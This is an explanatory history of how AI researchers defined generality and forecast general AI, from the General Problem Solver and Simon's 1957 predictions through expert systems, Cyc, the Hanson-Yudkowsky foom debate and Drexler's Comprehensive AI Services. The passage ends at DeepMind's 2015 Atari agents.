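# Expert forecasts of AI generality and their revision after general-purpose models

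## What it means for an AI system or a forecast to be general

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do. Since the field began in the 1950s, its researchers have disagreed about what success would look like. Some expected a single system that could handle many kinds of task, while others expected a growing number of specialised systems, each built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, translating or reading X-rays. Both sides made forecasts, and the arrival of large language models is a reason to review how accurate those forecasts were. These models, which include systems such as ChatGPT, learn from huge quantities of text and then answer requests in ordinary language.

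That check requires careful wording, because a forecast that machines will one day do everything doesn't imply that any single machine will. Calling a system "general" can also mean three different things.

Breadth means that one system does many tasks. Transfer means that training on some tasks improves performance on others; it is negative when that training makes performance worse. Quick learning means that a system can pick up a new task from little experience. A system can have one of these properties without another. A product that puts a chess engine, a translator and a tax calculator behind one menu has breadth, but no part of it benefits from the others. A translation system that gets better at Portuguese because its developers also trained it on Spanish shows transfer within a narrow field. A program that could learn any card game from two demonstrations, but nothing else, would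 be a quick learner with little breadth. The generality of a system is the range of different tasks it can do, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained it.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a slightly different list in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan's interview with him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system as widely capable as a person. The aspects of generality he listed were coping with a wide range of environments, learning from only a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. He suspected that the three go together because a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but not when environments vary, data is scarce or projects are long. He may well be right, but this is a claim about how machines work, and a definition of generality that required all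 three would assume it is true.

### Definitions of general intelligence

The most widely quoted definition of intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They condensed it from the many definitions they gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which treats intelligence as a property of an individual agent and regards the ability to learn as implicit. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks their definition among the closest things the field has to a consensus.

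Legg and Hutter also turned the sentence into a formula. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions in reply; an environment is whatever sends the observations and rewards. They take every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, cap the total reward available in each at 1, and add up how well the agent can expect to do:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

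Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect in it, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Nobody can compute K exactly, only approximate it, which makes the formula more useful for thinking about agents than for testing them. Some comparisons are still clear. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does superbly in one rather complex environment and badly in almost all others. Legg and Hutter rate it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and picks the action with the best record nine times in ten.

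The formula doesn't depend on the agent's internal workings, so a bundle of specialised programs counts as one agent. It also doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its abilities, and François Chollet, then at Google, disagreed with the usual ways of testing AI on this second point.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge, which he calls priors, or by supplying training data. His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored. Given unlimited data from a video game, the table could play that game at any level of skill but would be useless for anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into new skills over a range of tasks, allowing for how hard it is to generalize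 from the experience to the tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. On this view, Deep Blue's skill at chess is evidence of its engineers' intelligence rather than its own.

Chollet's definition applies to whatever produces the skill. In one of his illustrations, the "intelligent system" is the algorithm that trains networks to play games, and the trained network for a single game is only a "skill program". A language model that works out a task from a few examples in a user's request could arguably count as either.

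Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those already met. A classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally, while a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would generalise broadly. He reserves the word "generality" for open-ended adaptation across the whole range of human tasks. He admits that this is general only in a limited sense, since people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers and cannot find their way around in four dimensions. He still thinks a human yardstick is necessary, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible mind. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition centred on human beings should not be called "general". This is a fair objection to the word, but it matters less for forecasts, which are mostly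 about human work.

Breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Morris and colleagues in 2023 separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it does, but classed breadth only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 and proposed five levels of breadth, the highest reserved for a system that covers every human cognitive task.

Ngo's own distinction, from 2020, concerns how a system comes to do well. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. He compared this to electricity, a general technology for which somebody still has to design every appliance. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles a new task with little or no training on it by reusing what it learned elsewhere, much as people run companies with skills they picked up in childhood. Ngo expected the task-based approach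 to go a long way where data is plentiful, and to work better than the other approach for self-driving cars. He expected it to fail for jobs like that of a chief executive, where there are few examples to learn from and every decision depends on a great deal of context. He also warned that the distinction is a spectrum, because it depends on where one task ends and another begins. For example, if a program learns a board game by playing against itself and then meets human opponents with different styles, this could be described as either a new task or the same one.

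### How language models learn, and how researchers test them

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples or tasks. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model does the task from those. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many tasks. It is also called a foundation model when others adapt it to their own uses. To find out whether such a model can go beyond its training, researchers test it on held-out tasks, which they deliberately left out of that training. Holding out only examples is a weaker check, because when a model trained to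 grade film reviews grades a new one, the task is familiar from training. Chollet also wants a stricter check, using tasks that the developers have not seen, since they could otherwise prepare the system for them. Pretraining makes it hard to be sure that a task is new to the model, because a task left out of fine-tuning may still have appeared in the pretraining text.

### What the forecast questions cover

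Much of the evidence on what experts expect comes from surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two of these surveys, from 2022 and 2023, and compares them with one from 2016. The surveys include two questions about machines that surpass people in every area.

One question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey told respondents to "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as acceptance on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The other question concerns full automation of labour (FAOL). The survey counts an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply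 than human workers". FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" to that standard.

Neither wording specifies the number of machines, and "unaided" rules out only human help. If human work consisted of a thousand tasks, and engineers had built a separate program for each one, excellent at that task and useless at the other 999, HLMI would have arrived. The wording requires a machine for every task, which is a weaker condition than one machine that does every task. So a date for HLMI is not a date for a general system. A general system of modest skill could appear decades before HLMI, while a single system that beat people at everything could not appear before HLMI and might come long after it, or never.

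In practice, HLMI may still require a general system. "Every task" presumably includes tasks with hardly any data and tasks that nobody has thought of yet, and if Ngo is right about chief executives, the last tasks to be automated will require systems that generalise. But this is a separate belief about engineering, and two respondents who disagree about it can still forecast the same year for HLMI.

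The wording also does not show what respondents had in mind. In the 2023 survey, they put FAOL some seventy years later than HLMI, which surprised Grace and colleagues, since an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. In the preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested, among other explanations, that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. If respondents can misread a question that much, many may also have pictured one very clever machine when they read "machines", and their answers are compatible with either one machine or several.

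A forecasting question can make generality a requirement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about the first artificial general intelligence lists several tests and requires a "unified" system to pass them. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a school mathematics problem or report on its progress in a video game, and it may not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". These requirements test breadth. The question also tests learning, by requiring the system to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, but it does not directly test transfer.

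Forecasters usually give probabilities, and a person's median forecast is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when its members' answers are put in order. To calculate the 50% year in the surveys, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This year can differ from the group's median forecast. If three forecasters give an event a 95%, a 45% and a 30% chance of happening by 2050, the middle forecaster's even-odds year is later than 2050, but the average chance is already about 57%, so the averaged curve crosses 50% before then. The results also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while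 those who named probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

### Ten systems against one

Suppose there are ten tests, each of a different kind of task. One laboratory builds ten specialised systems, each of which passes only its own test. Another builds a single system that passes seven of the tests. Which laboratory has the more general AI?

If the ten tests stood for all human work, and passing meant doing the work better and more cheaply than people, the ten specialists would satisfy the definition of HLMI. They would also satisfy FAOL if each test stood for an occupation. The single system would satisfy neither definition because it passes only seven tests, though it is much broader than any of the specialists, which pass one each. Neither laboratory would satisfy a question like the one on Metaculus, which requires a single unified system to pass every item.

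Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the result depends on whether the specialists are combined into one agent. Separately, each specialist resembles Deep Blue. If the first laboratory adds a small program that recognises each test and sends it to the right specialist, the bundle becomes one agent that passes all ten tests and beats its rival on those ten environments. But the sum also includes every other environment, where the bundle has little to offer and the single system might do better. The single system's seven passes suggest that it would, but only weakly. Some researchers would be content with the bundle. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that enough specialists, if they could resolve conflicts and share information, might show many of the useful properties of AGI without any single all-knowing model.

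Pass marks alone are not enough for Chollet or Ngo, who would also need to know how the single system came to pass its seven tests. If its developers trained it on thousands of practice papers for each test, they produced seven skills in the same way that the first laboratory produced ten, and both laboratories have taken Ngo's task-based approach. If all seven were held-out tasks and the system managed them from a handful of examples, it generalises in Ngo's sense. It also has some claim to intelligence in Chollet's sense, though how much depends on what its developers built in and how much text it was trained on beforehand.

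Testing for transfer requires another experiment. The rival laboratory would have to train seven new copies of its system, each on the material for only one test, and compare them with the system trained on everything. If the joint system did better, training on some tasks had improved performance on others, but if it did worse, the first laboratory had a good reason to build ten separate systems.

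## 1956 to 2007: From general problem solvers to specialised programs

Several of AI's founders expected machines to match the whole range of human thought within their own careers. Researchers date the field's start to a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, places the peak of this optimism between then and 1973, and concluded that some early researchers, though not all, thought a couple of decades might be enough.

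One reason was that early programs succeeded at work that educated people find hard. The Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it tried from Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one of its proofs was more elegant than the original. This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* describes how such programs seemed to confirm an idea as old as Aristotle, that reasoning is the glory of human intelligence, which would mean that researchers had begun with the hardest part.

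Another reason was the belief that a few principles lie behind all intelligent behaviour, so that a researcher who found them in one activity could apply them to the rest. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to do this with their next program.

### The General Problem Solver at work

The first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) dates from 1957. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, documented a later version in detail and printed its run on a small logic puzzle. The program had to turn one expression into another using a fixed list of rules for deriving new expressions from old ones. The rules needed for this puzzle only rewrite an expression, without changing its meaning. In words, the start was "R, and if not P then Q" and the goal was "Q or P, and R", where the letters stand for any statements. Leaving out dead ends, the method goes like this:

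1. GPS compares the start with the goal. R comes first in one and last in the other, so there is a difference in position.
2. It looks up this difference in a table that lists the rules likely to reduce each kind of difference. One of them lets the two sides of an "and" change places. GPS sets the subgoal of applying that rule, and gets "if not P then Q, and R".
3. It compares the new expression with the goal. R is now in the right place, but the other part is an "if" where the goal has an "or". The table leads to a rule that turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives "P or Q, and R".
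4. The only remaining difference is the order of P and Q. A rule for swapping the sides of an "or" removes it, the next comparison finds no difference, and GPS stops.

If a rule doesn't fit an expression, GPS sets a further subgoal of changing the expression until it does. If a subgoal leads nowhere, the program can go back to an earlier one. This procedure is called means-ends analysis, and nothing in it is specific to logic.

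But the table is specific to logic, and people wrote it. Newell divided the program into a core, which dealt only with "objects", "operators" and "differences" in the abstract, and a "task environment" for each class of problem. The logic environment contained the rules, the routines for detecting differences, the tests for whether two expressions were the same, and the table connecting differences to rules. The core used about 4,700 words of computer memory and the logic environment another 2,100.

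This version had only one other complete environment, for the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries. That environment needed about 900 words, including a new routine for making the moves, because the format for logical rules didn't suit them. When GPS switched from one environment to the other, it blanked out everything from the old one so that leftover routines couldn't interfere.

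GPS reused its core across different kinds of problem, which was a step towards breadth. But for each new kind, its programmers had to decide what counted as a difference and which moves might reduce it, and that is a large part of understanding a problem. Newell described the wide range of tasks as "an aspiration".

### What the founders forecast

Simon made the best-known early forecasts in a speech to operations researchers in November 1957. He had prepared the speech with Newell, and they published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. He also predicted, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" the range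 of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) show which programs Simon based his forecast on. One learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and others proved theorems, designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers and composed music. Each was a separate program, and Simon warned that examples of the new kind of problem-solving were still very few. His term "machines", as in the later surveys, could mean one system or hundreds, though Muehlhauser thinks the speech sounds like a forecast of highly general systems within a few decades.

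Simon wanted computers to do the kind of work that Ngo would later say requires generalisation. He and Newell argued that most executive decisions have no clear numerical goal and no known method of calculation. Drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is a matter of finding words. They believed that rules of thumb like those in their programs would soon let computers handle such problems too.

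In 1960 Simon forecast that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people make too much of this, because Simon added that humans would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. This is only a partial defence, since people can have a comparative advantage in something even when machines do everything better. But the passage suggests that Simon pictured a workplace where people and many automatic devices shared the work, rather than a single artificial mind.

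The mathematician I. J. Good was clearer that he meant one machine. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His forecasts, collected by Muehlhauser, changed over time. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 for the explosion of scientific progress that such a machine would start. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. These events aren't quite the same, but if they are close enough to compare, his estimate of the time remaining grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970.

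Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The 1967 forecast is very broad, but it could also come true if machines took over the compartments one at a time.

A much more extreme forecast is often attributed to Minsky. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. He denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. His denial is credible because other researchers also complained of invented quotations, and the article got Alan Turing's name wrong. The quotation shouldn't count as evidence of what Minsky expected.

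The optimists may not have been typical. Most early publications gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser points out that sceptics had less reason to write one down. The earliest survey he found, from 1972, gives a better idea of opinion across the field. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when there would be "computing systems exhibiting intelligence at [the] adult human level". Of those who replied, 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later (figures are rounded). The median answer was between 1992 and 2022. The survey doesn't seem to have asked how confident the respondents were, and "computing systems" leaves open whether they pictured one broad system or many narrow ones. The next survey on the question that Muehlhauser knew of was from 2005.

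### Chess as a test of general intelligence

Simon had reason to put chess first on his list of predictions. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in 1949, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had recommended the game as a starting point for research because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor too difficult, and people generally think that playing it well requires thought. Shannon argued that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

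Many of his successors hoped for more. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled early researchers' faith that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human intellectual behaviour. They added that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant players are unexceptional at everything else. In the 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study to learn about heredity in general. Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 1981 interview in which he called the study of computer chess the most important scientific study in the world.

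In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter forecast that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat everyone at it. He expected that programs able to do so would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, had described how the strong chess programs of the mid-1970s relied on careful engineering and a search of about a million positions per move. Deep Blue used a similar approach on much faster hardware.

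This single counterexample was enough to refute Hofstadter's forecast. He would revise much more than his view of chess after ChatGPT. Deep Blue also undermined the older belief. Researchers had hoped that building a champion would require them to discover abilities that human champions also use outside chess, but IBM's engineers had built one without doing so. Monty Newborn, who had organised computer chess tournaments for years, called Kasparov's defeat "the end of the experiment" in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013). Human champions may well rely on such general abilities, and Deep Blue is no evidence against that.

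Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, in a machine with almost none of the range he had expected machines to have. A year later, a philosopher asked him for the prediction's reference, in an exchange published as Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. Simon called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

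### Expert systems and Cyc

Most of the field had given up on breadth, at least as a near-term aim, long before Deep Blue won. Newell's 1983 history describes how this happened. The early programs each took on one difficult, well-defined task, and critics within the field objected that none of them had common sense. For about ten years from the mid-1960s, many researchers therefore worked on everyday reasoning, using toy problems such as how a monkey might reach some bananas. By 1975 interest had moved to large practical problems, and to the idea that expertise consists mainly of extensive specific knowledge. Newell warned that he was a partisan in some of these disputes, but others remembered the change similarly. Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, wrote in 1995 that some time in the 1970s the field turned from "general problem-solving systems to developing expert programs". One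 reason he gave, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, was that building general systems was "very hard".

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". These systems were specialised, so each job needed a new program. The first commercial success was R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Digital had 40 expert systems by 1988. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use, which together saved about $10 million a year, and was developing 500 more.

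The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that early successes on simple problems would not extend to harder ones. He thought people rely on a sense of what matters in a situation, which they don't get by following explicit rules. A chess player, for example, notices a promising part of the board before working out any moves. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak but judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. It was less reliable about what machines could never do. Deep Blue won at chess by calculating enormous numbers of moves. Dreyfus also often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of his day. Shannon had expressed a similar doubt more carefully in 1961, when he suggested that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a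 different type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described job.

Forecasts of human-level AI almost disappeared in these years. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power rather than on expert systems. Even during the boom, senior researchers were nervous about promising too much. At a panel in 1984, they introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the collapse they feared would follow.

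Cyc, a large project that Douglas Lenat started the same year, still aimed at breadth. It was based at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's plan to build intelligent computers. Lenat thought expert systems failed outside their subjects because they lacked the ordinary knowledge that people share. One of his examples was a medical program that might diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty car. Cyc's staff set out to write this knowledge down by hand, in a formal language, as statements about objects, events, people and causes, so that many different programs could use it.

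In a sense, this reversed the approach of GPS, which had a general method but needed people to supply knowledge for each kind of problem. Lenat wanted to supply the knowledge once, for all problems. He expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough hand-coded knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading. More than twenty years later, Cyc was unfinished and people were still writing entries when the economist Robin Hanson brought it into a dispute about general learners in 2008.

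## 2008 to 2019: The dispute over one general learner or many specialised systems

Hanson liked Cyc because he thought a capable machine would, above all, need to know a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, thought the project was close to worthless. Yudkowsky worked at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that at the time hoped to build a self-improving AI itself. They argued in blog posts in late 2008 and before an audience in 2011. MIRI collected the exchanges in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, very large increase in one AI's abilities.

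Hanson and Yudkowsky were officially debating speed. Both believed that an economy full of intelligent machines would grow much faster than today's. Yudkowsky also expected a single AI to become far more capable than everything around it within weeks or even hours, and Hanson didn't. But each man's answer depended on whether he thought one design could be good at thinking in general or people would have to assemble general ability from a great many separate pieces. Either of these views about breadth could be right whether progress was fast or slow.

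### Many small contributions or a few insights

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the tools to itself until they are good enough to take over most industries. He then described the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had foreseen modern computing in detail, yet by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough to make a tool effective, because it also needs "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason for AI to be different.

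Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Lenat's Cyc. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a self-improving program that Yudkowsky admired, and had concluded from it that programs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained hardly any knowledge at all. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, quotes a test he proposed, which was to replace all the English names in a program with random labels and see what it could still do. He thought Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but Cyc would have little left except some simple mathematics.

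Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two species' brains are similar in design, and the human brain is only about four times as large, yet people are vastly more powerful. He inferred that modest changes in design can bring enormous gains, and that an AI able to redesign itself might go much further. He didn't think hardware was the obstacle, and guessed that with the right algorithms, a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's.

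He also thought a general AI would mostly fail to work until all its parts were in place, and would then change as abruptly as our ancestors did. This implied that people should not expect years of systems that were broadly competent but mediocre.

After the live debate, Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, narrowed the disagreement to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would be. If a few of them were very powerful, the first team to find one could build an AI that was better than all its rivals at finding the next, and at learning everything else. Yudkowsky had offered several reasons to expect such insights, and some were about why people are so versatile:

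- People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which might point to a common mechanism. Hanson answered that clever people may marry each other, that abilities may support one another, or that brains may differ in some overall chemical resource. None of these would require a special design.
- People dominate chimpanzees. Hanson credited culture, which language made easier to pass on and which brings little benefit until there is enough of it.
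- The invention of science brought progress in many different fields. Hanson thought it had needed a large enough community, with no change in anyone's brain.

The appeal to culture explains how a person comes to know physics, but not why a child can learn physics, law or carpentry with the same brain. Something about the brain's design must allow for that.

Hanson based his own case largely on the history of innovation, in which most of the value comes from many small improvements and widely useful innovations are rarer. Since intelligence covers almost every mental task, he argued, a single insight that improved all of it would be extraordinary. He thought AI's recent successes owed more to cheaper hardware and the combination of many small contributions than to any single insight. His example was Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. His later book *The Age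 of Em*, in a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, compared the rival scenario to a comic-book plot about a villain with a secret laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Sharing would make it easier for a market of specialised systems to keep up with a general one. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work. He argued that if two AIs each form their own concept of an apple and build on it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages, even if the AIs have the same basic design. Hanson expected sharing to become easier, because new technologies usually start out in many forms and later become standardised.

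The case for one general learner and the case for many specialised systems each combined answers to several questions: how many ideas an AI's builders need, how much the AI has to know, and who supplies that knowledge. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky that the design might be simple and with Hanson that the machine would need enormous knowledge, and still expect the machine to collect that knowledge itself. Hanson's 2011 forecast that superintelligent machines would rely mainly on "vast mental content and computational resources" is compatible with this view, but his enthusiasm for Cyc was a bet on people writing the content down.

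Neither man gave a narrow date. Yudkowsky told readers, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either." Hanson's favourite route to human-level machines was brain emulation, or copying human brains into software, rather than building software tools. The mathematician Häggström (2013) described him as expecting researchers to do this, and a copied brain would be as versatile as its original. In a research proposal to Open Philanthropy, Hanson listed brain emulation, a fairly steady accumulation of software tools and a breakthrough in the design of minds as separate possibilities. The dispute over specialised systems concerns only the last two.

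### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with the rules but no human games. At each turn a neural network suggested promising moves and the program looked ahead along them. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the moves that had looked best after the search. Earlier versions had started from expert games and used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and surpassed human players after three days.

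In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected the need for accumulated human knowledge to prevent rapid gains, but the program improved after DeepMind discarded centuries of that knowledge. Hanson also expected a laboratory to depend on components from many other companies, but DeepMind had used something much simpler. Yudkowsky added that within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human ability. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". But he argued that Go programs should not have improved in this way if progress were bound to be slow and specific to each domain.

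Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and doubted it was close to the last one needed. He argued that most software solves problems with complicated combinations of these tools, in which the many details matter more than the overall design. He thought average progress across all fields had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries. In his view, the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that were both strong and broad. The human brain was arguably one, and he expected more evidence from artificial ones once they existed.

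Hanson was right that the result showed little about breadth. A network trained on Go could do nothing else, and the method needed a game with exact rules, which a computer could play millions of times and score without error. Yudkowsky's two-year figure is evidence that progress can be fast, but only at one game. Hanson could still have conceded more. He had expected capable systems to draw on a great deal of accumulated content, but DeepMind had improved the program by removing the human content and simplifying the design. A reader of the exchange suggested that a long series of AI systems that became more capable without becoming more complex would be stronger evidence. AlphaGo Zero would be at most one entry in such a series.

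### Drexler's AI services

The fullest case for many specialised systems came from Drexler (2019), an engineer better known for his work on nanotechnology. *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a growing collection of task-focused services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. He argued against the common assumption that the most advanced AI would be a single agent that could do everything, pursued its own goals and rewrote its own code.

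He started from the services people want from AI, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. Commercial or military competition rewards these services whether or not a single agent provides them, and no single service needs every ability. If customers keep asking for new services, developers have to keep adding abilities, but this work is also a series of tasks. Engineers define what the new system should do, then design, test, release and improve it, and they had already begun to automate parts of this process. The capacity to learn new tasks, which other writers placed inside one artificial mind, could therefore belong to the development process rather than to its products.

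The collection would then be general even if no single system in it was. Drexler said that the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) was effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. In the earlier example of ten tests, a laboratory following his model would have ten specialised systems and the means to build an eleventh when someone requested it.

Drexler expected the services themselves to be made of components. A self-driving car that talked to its passengers would have components for vision, planning, recognising speech and interpreting it. He thought that engineers build broad systems by combining narrower ones, and that it was therefore a mistake to start with an imaginary all-purpose mind and ask how to divide it up. Some components would coordinate others, and with enough services the collection would cover the whole range of tasks, though a user might see only one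 smooth interface.

This view assumes that parts built for separate purposes will work at least as well as one system trained on everything. The obvious challenge came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers had combined it with end-to-end training, where one network learns to go from raw input to final action and has no components that match identifiable parts of the task. If that method worked for everything, there would be no separate services to combine.

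Drexler responded by considering a single network trained this way to hold conversations, drive vehicles and do AI research. Its developers would have to choose inputs, outputs, an internal structure and measures of success that let it learn all these tasks efficiently and well. Teh and colleagues had found in 2017 that transfer was difficult even across similar games. Drexler therefore questioned why anyone would expect "a compelling advantage" from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks.

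Drexler preferred to train components in depth and reuse each one in many systems. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so a car that learned only from driving might never learn to expect them. A component that had learned about people in many settings could supply that knowledge. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics could use a component specialised in mathematics. Drexler described this reuse as a powerful form of transfer.

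The playground example also supports the case for one general learner, because it shows that experience gained elsewhere can improve driving. Under Drexler's approach, engineers have to foresee that a car needs to know about children at play and connect it to the right component. If a single network learned from both roads and playgrounds, nobody would have to foresee the connection, as long as learning one didn't interfere with learning the other. So his argument depends heavily on how badly tasks interfere with each other in training, which is an empirical question.

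Drexler's forecast allowed for more generality than people who remember him as predicting narrow AI may realise. He held that a system could focus on one task and still have very broad knowledge of the world. Such knowledge can improve a translation, for example, and translation systems were already learning from open-ended collections of text and developing representations of meaning that were not specific to any one language. He thought specialised modules could learn from diverse and overlapping subjects. He also thought somebody would probably build AGI eventually unless others actively prevented it, since advanced AI services would make it easier to build. His model was partly a recommendation, because he considered separate components easier to test and control. If developers ignored that recommendation, it would count against his forecast but would not show that the recommendation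 was wrong.

His model is so broad that it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong. A translator with encyclopaedic knowledge and a program that builds other programs both fit it. His claim about training is easier to test. He expected developers to get better results from components trained in depth than from one undifferentiated system trained on very different tasks.

### What the experiments showed before GPT-2

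The best-known success of reinforcement learning at the time was a general method for making specialised systems. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* an agent that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and performed at a level comparable to a professional games tester across the set. They used the same network design and settings for every game but trained a separate network for each one, so the network that had mastered *Breakout* could not play *Pong*. Drexler could have used this method as an example of a service that develops other services.

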